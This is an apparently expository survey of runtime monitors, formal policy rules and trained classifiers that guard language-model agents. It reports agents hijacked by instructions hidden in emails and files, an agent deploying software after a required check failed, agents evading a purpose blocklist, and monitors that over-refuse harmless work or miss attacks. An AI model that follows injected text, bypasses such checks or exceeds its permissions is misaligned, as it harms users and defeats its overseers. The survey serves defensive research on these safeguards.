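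A budget rule assigns each action a cost and limits the total. An exact decision diagram, a special kind of d-DNNF, tracks the running total and can need exponentially many states. In *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs*, Gopalan, Klivans and Meka (2010) group totals that leave almost the same number of continuations that stay within the limit, and round each total down to the lowest in its group. The resulting diagram is liberal because it accepts every selection within the budget and some that exceed it. The accepted set is at most 1 + ε times as large as the allowed one, and the diagram's size is polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε. However, an agent that always spends as much as it can would encounter the wrongly accepted selections more often than this ratio suggests.

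Such approximations pose another problem in a probabilistic logic shield, because the shield's probabilities change at every step. An exact circuit works for any probabilities, but the error bound of an approximate one holds only for the distribution its designers chose. A conservative circuit would still never overestimate an action's safety. But the shield compares actions, so underestimating the safety of one makes the others more likely. If the circuit put the safety of braking at 50% instead of 100%, the car in the example would accelerate 17% of the time instead of 15%.

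## Temporal rules checked on the recorded actions of language-model agents

Shields for water tanks and cars need a model of the environment, or at least probabilities from sensors. Nobody has such a model for an agent that reads email and pays bills, but the agent leaves a log of its tool calls, and a monitor can check this log against rules about the order of the calls, like the file rule. Kekatos and colleagues tested how well such rules detect attacks by replaying other researchers' published logs. They ran no agents, so their results show which runs a monitor would flag, but not how an agent would react to a refusal.

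### From tool calls to typed events

Their program first assigns each call to a class by looking for certain words in the tool's name. For example, it classes a call as destructive if the name contains "delete", "cancel" or "purge". The other risky classes are switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or configuration. Words such as "confirm" or "consent" mark an approval. Calls that only read, or that match no class, produce no event.

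Each risky class has one rule, which requires an earlier approval for every action in that class. For destructive actions, it is the formula introduced with the file rule:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

MonPoly, an existing monitoring tool, then searches the events for violations. Chain 395, which contains a confirmed deletion, shrinks to two events, approval(395) and destructive(395), and passes. Chain 0, which contains an unapproved export, shrinks to the single event export(0), and MonPoly flags it.

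The number in brackets identifies the chain, not the file. The program drops each call's arguments at this stage, so an approval for one file also allows another to be deleted. In this respect, the compiled rule is a liberal approximation of the formula.

Matching words in names also causes errors. The program originally looked for "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack", so it counted a tool that invites users to the messaging service Slack as an approval. This silenced every later rule in the run. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this error and a similar one before computing their main results. The corrected program classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools correctly.

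### What the rules flagged

Most of the logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files and other material that an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, 1,931 attacks succeeded, and the five rules flagged 70.1% of them. The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

The second collection, STAC, contains 483 attack chains in which individually harmless calls lead up to a harmful last step. The rules flagged that step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Three other monitors, one of them with a computer-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 chains, so the errors come from the rules and the logs, not from the checking. Most of the missed chains end in an action outside the five classes, such as a calendar change. Chain 395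 was missed because it contains a confirmation.

The AgentDojo results vary widely between types of task.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% | 2.9 |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% | 4.1 |

The detection rate for banking is very high because most banking tasks involve a payment, so the rules flag nearly every run, attacked or not. They would flag many of the attacked runs for the user's own payment alone. Travel tasks involve few payments or messages, so the rules flag few runs of either kind. The ratio of the two rates is a better measure of how informative an alarm is to the operator, and banking has the worst ratio of the four.

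A monitor that blocks actions also has to raise its alarm in time. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. The user's own task may again have triggered some of the early alarms.

### Why the false-alarm rate is so high

None of the AgentDojo logs contains an approval. If approved(a) is never true, the rule reduces to

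□ ∀a ¬destructive(a)

or "no destructive action, ever". A simple list of risky tool names would give the same verdicts without any temporal logic.

In AgentDojo, the user states the whole task in one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve actions along the way. A request such as "pay this bill" arguably approves the payment, but the program checks only tool names for approvals. It can therefore raise an alarm that correctly applies the formula to a payment the user wanted.

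In STAC, users send an average of 2.6 messages per chain, but only three of the 483 chains contain explicit permission before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent has to ask before it changes anything, and found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. So approvals appear in logs when the task requires them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to test how well the rules would work when approvals are present.

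### How many alarms would be real

Attacked runs far outnumber harmless ones in AgentDojo, which would be unusual in everyday use. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 runs and attackers succeed in 1% of them. The rules would flag 0.701 × 100 ≈ 70 attacked runs and 0.293 × 9,900 ≈ 2,900 harmless ones, so only about 2.4% of the alarms would be real. Across the confidence interval, the number of false alarms ranges from about 2,200 to 3,700.

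Under the cost rule for single decisions, blocking every flagged run is worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than 41 times as bad as a false refusal. That may be true for large bank transfers but is unlikely to be true for most emails. The temporal rules are somewhat more useful for choosing which runs a person should review. Reviewing all of the about 2,970 flagged runs would uncover 70 attacks, while the same number of randomly chosen runs would contain about 30. Kekatos and colleagues also recommend using the rules for review, not blocking.

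Trained detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen run without an attack 87.9% of the time. Yet if 2% of runs are attacks, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that are true also depends on which runs without attacks are in the test. It was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones.

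### Rules about the origin of data

The arguments of a call can separate cases that its name can't. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. A rule about the payee p tells them apart:

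□ ∀p (transfer(p) → ♦ known_payee(p))

A payee is known if an earlier record lists it as a sender or recipient. A similar rule for office work allows email only to addresses that an earlier tool result lists as a contact or participant. The table compares each of these rules with the generic rule for the same type of action.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
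| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any message or export without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

These samples are small, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It can't add any, because it flags only payments that the generic rule also flags.

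The improvement is still too small for automatic blocking. If 1% of runs were attacked, the payee rule would raise about 34 false alarms for each real one. The other generic rules, if left active, still flag many of the same runs. Across all four task types, adding both refinements lowered the share of harmless runs flagged only from 29.0% to 24.2%.

### What the log has to contain

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves that an exact monitor exists if and only if any two histories that look the same in its log require the same verdict. If two such histories require different verdicts, any monitor that relies on this log will get one of them wrong, however much computing time it has.

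A small test shows that the type of missing information determines the type of error. An agent had to get approval for an incident before sending out a report on it. The test included six unsafe reports and two safe ones.

| What the monitor received | Unsafe reports sent | Safe reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| No approvals | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Approvals without incident numbers | 1 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

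The monitor was conservative when the log contained no approvals, because it blocked every report. It was liberal if incident numbers were missing, since an approval for incident A also allowed a report on incident B. The AgentDojo replay had both defects because its logs contained no approvals and the generic rules ignored arguments.

Omitting even irrelevant events from the log can change a monitor's verdict. If an approval is valid for six events and the log omits harmless diagnostic steps, an expired approval may still look valid. Extra steps can also change the verdict. A single call may make several facts true at once, and *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* warns that feeding them to the monitor as successive steps stretches time limits. The monitor also can't be more reliable than the log it checks.

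### VIGIL's solver queries

Li and colleagues' monitor, VIGIL, keeps the arguments. One example is a program that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent first estimates the camera's own motion, M, and a later step uses M to process the images. The policy requires the agent to validate M before using it. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but did not validate M.

VIGIL turns the log into a list of facts, such as "step 5 used M". It turns the rule into one condition per step: if the step uses a value, some earlier step must have validated the same value. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the facts are compatible with the rule. Here they aren't, so the solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts, which identifies step 5 as the call to block.

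Kautz and Selman needed approximations because some facts were unknown. VIGIL assumes the log is complete, so it treats anything absent from the log as not having happened. This leaves no unknowns, so the check is exact relative to the log and the formal rule. But if the agent validated M in a way that the log doesn't show, VIGIL will refuse a permissible step.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge each call as the agent proposes it, and with a language model that read the whole log.

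| Monitor | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| VIGIL without arguments | 46 | 13 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

Progent raised false alarms because its list of permitted calls left out many harmless ones. The second row shows how much worse a monitor performs when it ignores arguments. However, Li and colleagues kept a violating run in the test only if they could identify the violation from the log. This favours monitors that read logs, and the share of violations caught would probably be lower in everyday use.

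They also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents. It raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were real violations. In one violation, the agent deployed software with a command-line tool after the required version check had failed. The share of real alarms was this high partly because violations were common, occurring in at least 16% of the runs.

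### Contracts between an agent and its environment

The solver check takes 0.27 seconds per run on average. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe a faster method in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Each contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee that the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. For example, a contract may assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent gets approval before any refund and refunds at most $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the monitor blocks the call.

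Both parts are temporal formulas over yes-or-no tests, such as "the amount is at most 42". Counters outside the formula keep track of quantities like the number of calls. The program checks each formula by progression, the rewriting method that Winkler and colleagues tested, instead of building the full equivalent finite automaton. The time per call doesn't grow with the length of the log. The median time per call was 0.1 milliseconds with 38 to 65 contracts on one benchmark and 0.6 milliseconds with 43 contracts on another. As with other uses of progression, the program may raise an alarm late, but it never raises a false alarm with respect to the formula.

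When a monitor blocks a call, Xiao and colleagues remove that call from the monitored trace. Otherwise, if an agent attempted a refund without approval, the attempt would permanently violate the rule "no refund before approval", and the monitor would block every later call, even a refund with approval.

They tested the method on live agents with SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. The procedures permit some of the tasks but not others.

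| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The contracts caused almost no false refusals on SOPBench, whose procedures are graphs of conditions with exact thresholds and so contain little vague language to misinterpret. On recorded runs from 23 models, the contracts flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 models and at most 4.5% for the other four. They caught about 75% of unsafe runs overall, ranging from 55% to 100% by model. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. The model from the live test had the lowest catch rate, so the 98% may not hold for the whole benchmark.

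The AgentDojo results are much better than those of the five generic rules. The contracts block a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, is missing from the user's request, and isn't on a list of legitimate targets. In a replay, they reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, but also stopped 0.8% of harmless tasks. They therefore prevented about 71% of the attacks that would have succeeded, nearly the same share as the generic rules flagged. If 1% of 10,000 runs were attacked, the contracts would raise about 80 false alarms, compared with 2,900 for the generic rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own reference solutions, which an operator wouldn't have for a new task.

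Both teams also tested R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labeled for safety. Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues' contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe records and, judging from their reported precision, about 3% of the safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues attributed their low detection rate to harms that appear in the content of messages but not in the sequence of actions. Rules written for specific risks can evidently find many more of these harms. However, Xiao and colleagues derived their contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks, so the contracts may work less well elsewhere.

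Strict enforcement of a written policy can also block harmless behaviour. In another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, the policies forbid the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs in which it achieved the right result, so a monitor enforcing the rule would have interrupted nearly all of them.

### Refusals because of outdated data

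An agent's information can become outdated while it plans. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards that check for this just before an action takes effect. In the paper's main example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and tries to promote it for general use. The first guard blocks the promotion if anything in the system has changed since the agent read the data. The second blocks it if the snapshot's version number has changed. The third rechecks whether the conditions for promotion hold.

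| Change since the agent read the data | Still safe? | Any-change guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation has failed | no | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Audit field updated in the snapshot's record | yes | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Note written elsewhere | yes | blocks | allows | allows |

Zheng and colleagues tested 16 operations on a real database, with 1,600 harmless changes for each guard. The any-change guard blocked all of the actions, the version guard 80% and the condition guard none. The version guard blocked 80% because the test was designed so that four out of five harmless changes affected the record itself. In a test with 16 programs changing the data at random times, the version guard's false refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%.

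No guard let through an unsafe action when the declared conditions covered the danger. The researchers then added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that had since expired. The condition guard missed all five. The other two guards blocked the three that changed the record and missed the two that changed only other tables. The version guard wrongly refuses some safe actions, but in return it gives some protection against dangers that nobody wrote down.

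*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) checks an action further when a version has changed, instead of refusing it outright. If an agent wants to refund 80, the system allows it when the limit has changed to 90 and blocks it when the limit has changed to 50. This fallback check behind a conservative filter avoids most of the false refusals. But it tests only the declared conditions, so it would accept the expired approval that the version guard alone would have stopped.

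The version guard also needs a reliable version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the language model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the system recorded the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe actions.

The information in a refusal affects what the agent does next. After a justified block, four small open models retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried it in 1.6% of cases when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

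## Written policies translated into formal rules

The monitors for agent logs check formal rules, but most organisations start from a written policy, such as "refunds over $500 need a manager unless the item is faulty". This sentence doesn't define an exact set of allowed requests. It leaves open whether the limit applies to each refund or to all refunds on an order, and who decides that an item is faulty. A translator has to settle both questions, and could write either of these rules:

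- **Strict:** allow a refund if all refunds on the order total at most $500, or a manager has approved it, or an inspection has confirmed the fault that the customer reported.
- **Loose:** allow a refund if it is itself at most $500, or a manager has approved it, or the customer has reported a fault.

The loose rule allows everything the strict rule allows. Both allow every refund that a manager has approved. The table shows some requests without approval.

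| Request | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| $300, the only refund on the order | allows | allows |
| $700, inspection confirmed the fault | allows | allows |
| $700, customer reports a fault, no inspection | refuses | allows |
| $300, after an earlier $300 refund on the same order, no fault | refuses | allows |
| $700, no fault | refuses | refuses |

If the company meant the limit to apply to the whole order, the loose rule lets an agent pay out $5,000 in ten refunds of $500. If the company accepts customers' reports of faults, the strict rule wrongly blocks many refunds.

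### Why a solver can't detect a wrong translation

A translator might also write "under $500" instead of "over $500". The resulting formula is well-formed, and some requests satisfy it while others don't, as with the correct one, so a solver won't reject it. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that a score based only on the solver's verdict can do no better than chance at separating right translations from wrong ones with the same verdict.

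Researchers trained a language model to read a problem and its formal translation and estimate whether the two match. A solver produced the training labels by comparing each translation with a reference translation. On 950 test translations, the model ranked a randomly chosen correct one above a randomly chosen wrong one 96.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a method based on agreement among five samples. These estimates can help decide which translations a person should read first, but they don't guarantee that any particular rule is right. The reference translations may also misstate the text.

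### Sufficient and necessary formulas

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, look for formulas that err in a known direction rather than requiring an exact translation. A *sufficient* formula is a conservative approximation of the intended rule, and a *necessary* formula is a liberal one.

A monitor that enforces a policy needs a sufficient formula. Necessary formulas are useful to people who rely on the policy. For example, an accountant might assume that every refund over $500 has either a manager's approval or a reported fault. That assumption is the loose rule, which is true under either reading of the policy.

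Kautz and Selman also bound a theory from both sides, but their theory is already a formula, so a program can prove that the bounds are correct. Here the intended rule exists only in English, and a language model has to judge some of the steps. The method works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several formulas for the policy.
2. A solver compares every pair. It merges equivalent formulas and draws an arrow from u to v if v allows everything that u allows and more. The result is an *entailment graph*.
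3. A downward search looks for the loosest sufficient formulas. It starts from the strictest formulas and follows the arrows. Before moving from u to v, it asks a language model whether the policy permits all the cases that v would add, v ∧ ¬u.
4. An upward search looks for the strictest necessary formulas. It starts from the loosest formulas and follows the arrows backwards. Before moving from v to u, it asks whether the policy rules out all the cases that u would exclude.

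Suppose the model generates four formulas for the refund policy: the strict rule, the loose rule and the two mixtures. Suppose also that the company's handbook requires staff to accept customers' reports of faults but doesn't cover split refunds.

The downward search can move from the strict rule to the mixture with a limit per order and reported faults, because this adds exactly the refunds that the handbook permits. It stops there because moving on to the loose rule would add split refunds, which nothing in the handbook permits. The upward search stays at the loose rule because it can't exclude split refunds, which nothing forbids, or unconfirmed faults, which the handbook accepts.

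The cases where the two results differ are the *ambiguity residue*. In this example, it contains refunds of at most $500 that bring the order's total refunds above $500, with no approval and no reported fault. The company can resolve it by deciding whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order.

The questions can be this narrow because v allows only what u allows plus the cases in v ∧ ¬u. If u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when the policy permits all the added cases. Acar and Goldweber give computer-checked proofs that the downward search returns only sufficient formulas if the language model never wrongly accepts a step. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the search stops early at a stricter formula. Poor candidates can make the result too strict to be useful, but not unsafe.

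The same graph also works with different background information. One example is the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". When the background included a security standard for card payments, both searches ended at the same formula, which requires certificates from both sides and a signed token. When the background required only two independent layers of authentication, the searches left open what could count as the second layer.

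### Tests on cloud configuration rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 written rules for configuring Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the proposed formulas were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert determined each rule's intended meaning, partly by deploying configurations that followed or broke it. The table compares four ways of choosing a formula.

| Method | Matches the expert | Too strict | Too loose | No answer |
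|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of equivalent formulas | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Language model judges each formula separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One rule required logging for every method, or operation, of a web interface. Four of the ten proposed formulas allowed an interface with no methods, while three required at least one. The largest group was wrong because Amazon treats an interface without logging as a violation. The graph search selected the stricter formula.

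The method in the third row used the same model as the graph search but prompted it to judge whether each whole formula was sufficient. Its poor results suggest that the graph search did better because its questions were narrow. Of the steps the model accepted, a solver could check 23 against the expert's formula, and 22 of those were correct.

Finding no unsafe choices in 20 cases is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. In a larger test with 152 statements, a language model flagged 13 of the graph search's choices, and the researchers inspected those by hand. In three cases, the search had wrongly accepted a step. In the other ten, none of the proposed formulas was sufficient, so the search should have returned nothing. It returned a formula because the implementation assumes that the strictest candidates are sufficient.

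Acar and Goldweber count these ten as abstentions, which gives a success rate of 98%. Counting them as failures gives 91%. The true rate could be lower still, because nobody inspected the choices that the model didn't flag. The same model proposed the formulas, judged the steps and flagged suspect choices, so it may have missed its own misreadings.

### Translating policies into Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules. Each rule permits or forbids an action on a resource, sometimes with a condition such as "the amount is at most 500". Cedar denies a request if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it. The decision is exact, so mistakes come from the translation of the written policy or from the facts that Cedar receives.

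In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and policy documents. Cedar's software checks the rules, and then another language model judges whether they match the text. The table shows which kinds of fault each check can catch.

| Fault | What can catch it |
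|---|---|
| The rule compares the amount with a word, or names a tool that doesn't exist | parser and type checker |
| The conditions contradict each other, so the rule never applies | solver |
| The rule applies to every request | solver |
| "Over $500" has become "under $500" | a person or model that reads the policy |
| The rule overlooks split refunds | a person or model that reads the policy |

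Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. The policy, written by other researchers, had 88 rules, and those researchers had hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, the Cedar rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs, but also 253 of the 259 runs on the original tasks. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high block rates to the Cedar rules' broader coverage of the policy, but a rule that forbade all writing would have blocked even more runs. They didn't measure how many useful tasks an agent could complete under the Cedar rules, so we can't tell how many of the blocks were false refusals.

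The two rules that fired most often both require the user's confirmation before a write. If the recorded runs contained no valid confirmations, these rules would amount to a ban on writes, as the approval rules did in Kekatos and colleagues' replay of AgentDojo.

The generated rules also show how much a translator has to decide. The policy requires narrow queries, and the translation made this a limit of 50 results. An earlier version of another rule blocked a list of improper purposes for using patient data, but agents could get past it by stating a purpose that wasn't on the list, such as "audit". The new version accepts only the exact phrase "patient care", so it would presumably refuse "treating the patient". Four sections of the policy, covering topics such as how the agent presents itself and frames its clinical reasoning, have no Cedar rules because they concern the agent's text.

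### Approving a policy in small pieces

A reviewer can easily miss a fault in a long policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, therefore have a person or a language model approve the translation of one sentence at a time. A program combines the approved pieces into *floors*, which are requests that the finished policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what it may allow:

floor ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ ceiling

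A language model then writes the formal policy, and a solver checks it against these bounds. If the formal policy allows too much or too little, the solver usually returns an example, and the model tries again. The bounds stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by weakening them. If the written policy lists every permitted case, the floor and the ceiling coincide. Otherwise, the formal policy may allow or refuse requests between the two.

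In their example, members of a band may download the tracks of its new album. If each user only has the role "band member", members of any band can download the tracks. Cedar's checks would all pass, because the data format cannot express which band a user belongs to. Only a reviewer who compares the format with the written policy can catch the error.

Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 written requirements with known correct policies. It produced an equivalent policy for 178 of them, while the same model without the system did so for 132. Three runs didn't finish. In the remaining 19 cases, the policy passed every check against its own bounds, but the bounds were wrong. In 16 cases the floor included requests that the correct policy refuses, in two the ceiling excluded requests that it allows, and in one case both happened. Most of the translation errors were therefore liberal,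 which is worse for access control than conservative errors.

The test texts were more explicit than real policies. Of 316 requests based on three collections of real requirements, the system's policies could express 270 and decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested the system with human reviewers.

### A proved check before each tool call

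Cedar has no memory, so other software has to supply facts about earlier events, such as whether a user has confirmed a write. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use rules that can refer to the history of a run directly. They write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check proofs. Their monitor allows a tool call only if

- at least one rule permits it,
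- it meets every requirement that applies,
- no rule forbids it, and
- no rule causes an error during evaluation.

The last condition matters when data is missing. If a refund request has no amount, a program might treat "the amount is over 500" as false and skip the manager's approval. This monitor refuses the request instead.

Sankar and colleagues prove that the monitor's decision always agrees with the formal meaning of the rules. To conclude that an agent can't break the written policy, we need four further assumptions:

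- The software that reads the database reports it correctly.
- Every tool call that matters goes through the monitor.
- The Lean rules match the written policy. A language model drafted them and people corrected them, but they cover only the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce.
- The records of users' consent are right. In the tests, a language model generated these records from the conversation, and it sometimes got them wrong.

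On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, five small and medium-sized models made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs without the monitor, and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the written policy. They alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls the monitor stopped, so about one refusal in ten came from an overly strict translation. Errors where the Lean rules are too lenient are harder to count. A language model that read the written policy flagged 9.7% of the runs without the monitor and still flagged 6.5% of the runs with the monitor and hints. Some of these remaining flags were the model's own mistakes, while others involved requirements that the Lean rules left out.

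On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, the monitor reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also reduced the success rate of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules in this test gave agents no permission to change data. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes to data, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and harmless tasks were unaffected.

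Lean can also search for a similar call that the rules permit. In a replay of the τ²-bench runs, it found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong values in a call, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method.

The monitor can't prevent harm contained in the agent's answer. Attacks aimed at this kind of harm still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without the monitor.

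### Programs that ask a model for some of the facts

Rules about text need some judgement of meaning. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) translates a policy into a Python program that does the counting and logic and uses a small language model to answer narrow questions.

One of their tasks is to audit an automatic critic of short fitness messages. Each message must be one sentence, have fewer than 18 words, recommend a concrete action, avoid judgemental language and meet three other requirements.

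| Step | Performed by |
|---|---|
| Count the words and sentences | code |
| Decide whether the message meets the other five requirements | small model |
| Check the faults that the critic named | code for length, small model for the rest |
| Combine the answers into a verdict | code |

The code always gives the same answer for the same input, but it can still be a bad translation of the written policy. It detects a second sentence by looking for a semicolon, or for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and a capital letter. It therefore counts "Ask Dr. Lee about your knee" as two sentences, because of the full stop after "Dr".

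Compilation starts from a single question that contains the whole policy. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the program on labelled examples, traces each error to a question or to the code, and revises the program. It also writes new examples on which the program is likely to misapply the policy, and a separate call to the same model labels them using the full policy. This process repeats for up to eight rounds. Removing the new examples lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks by 4 to 6 percentage points. No solver checks the final program, so its correctness depends on how the strong model interprets the policy.

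The table compares the compiled programs with models that read the whole policy each time. The last row gives a score for overlap with the correct answers, and the others give accuracy.

| Task | GPT-5.4 nano reads the policy | GPT-5.4 nano runs the program | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs the program | Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the critic of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 78% | 96% |
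| Judge whether a support agent was right to call in a person | 56% | 82% | 91% | 78% |
| Check a research agent's plan | 59% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Find the parts of a screen that a user means | 38% | 78% | 89% | 83% |

Averaged over the tasks, DeepSeek with the compiled programs was 86% accurate, about the same as Gemini, a much more expensive model. GPT-5.5, another large model, reached 88.5% by reading the policy. At prices similar to DeepSeek's, running a program cost 9 to 47 times less than using Gemini, not counting compilation. The delay may not shrink as much as the cost, because a program can call a model several times, and some calls have to wait for earlier answers.

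The programs were also more consistent. When Mazza and Levi repeated the screen task five times, DeepSeek and another open model, both running the program, changed their answers on 5% to 7% of the examples. Gemini changed its answers on 26% and GPT-5.5 on 37%.

However, these programs don't err in a known direction. For the refund policy, code could check the amount, the order's total and the manager's approval exactly, while a small model judged from the customer's message and photos whether the item was faulty. To be cautious, the code could ask the model two differently worded questions and require both answers to confirm the fault. That would reduce missed violations, but a convincing fake photo could still make both answers wrong.

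## Classifiers trained from a written policy

Unlike Mazza and Levi's programs, which turn part of a policy into readable code, training a classifier turns the whole policy into numbers that nobody can read. The AI company Anthropic uses such classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers score each conversation for how harmful it looks, and the system blocks the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

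### From rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the compilation:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. In a version about chemical weapons, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item on the list. The item determines whether an example gets the label "harmless" or "harmful".
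3. A program translates and rephrases the examples, and adds versions that use known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.
4. Training adjusts another language model until its scores match the labels.

The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content. The permitted list includes harmful requests on other topics, such as creating a phishing scam, because this classifier screens only for chemical weapons. Training with examples of permitted content improved robustness against attacks by over 40%.

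In the 2025 system, one classifier reads the request and another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user has already seen the beginning. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the classifiers blocked 96.7%. In about 1.2% of all attempts, the user would have received harmful information before the block.

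### Why the errors have no fixed direction

A classifier trained from a written policy can cause both false refusals and missed violations, so it is neither a conservative nor a liberal approximation. Both errors can arise when the language model that writes the training examples misreads a rule and mislabels an example. They can also arise because the examples can't cover every case, so the classifier has to judge new requests by their similarity to old ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a classifier trained on labelled examples "never actually sees the safety policy".

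A solver can't check the classifier against the constitution, because neither is a logical formula. Lowering the classifier's threshold makes missed violations rarer, but only refusing everything is certain to prevent them.

### Choosing the threshold

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by first limiting false refusals. For example, the classifiers could refuse at most 0.5% more of the longer conversations in a public collection of ordinary chats. Of the thresholds that met these limits, they picked those that caught the most attacks. A conservative approximation would instead limit missed attacks first, then reduce false refusals as far as that limit allows.

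An early prototype classifier, built mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained on the chemical-weapons constitution, refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on. The Claude model alone refused 14% of them.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. This table uses invented rates to show how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

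| Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests missed | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,990 (1%) | 4 (0.4%) | 9% |
| Medium | 999 (0.1%) | 28 (2.8%) | 49% |
| High | 100 (0.01%) | 100 (10%) | 90% |

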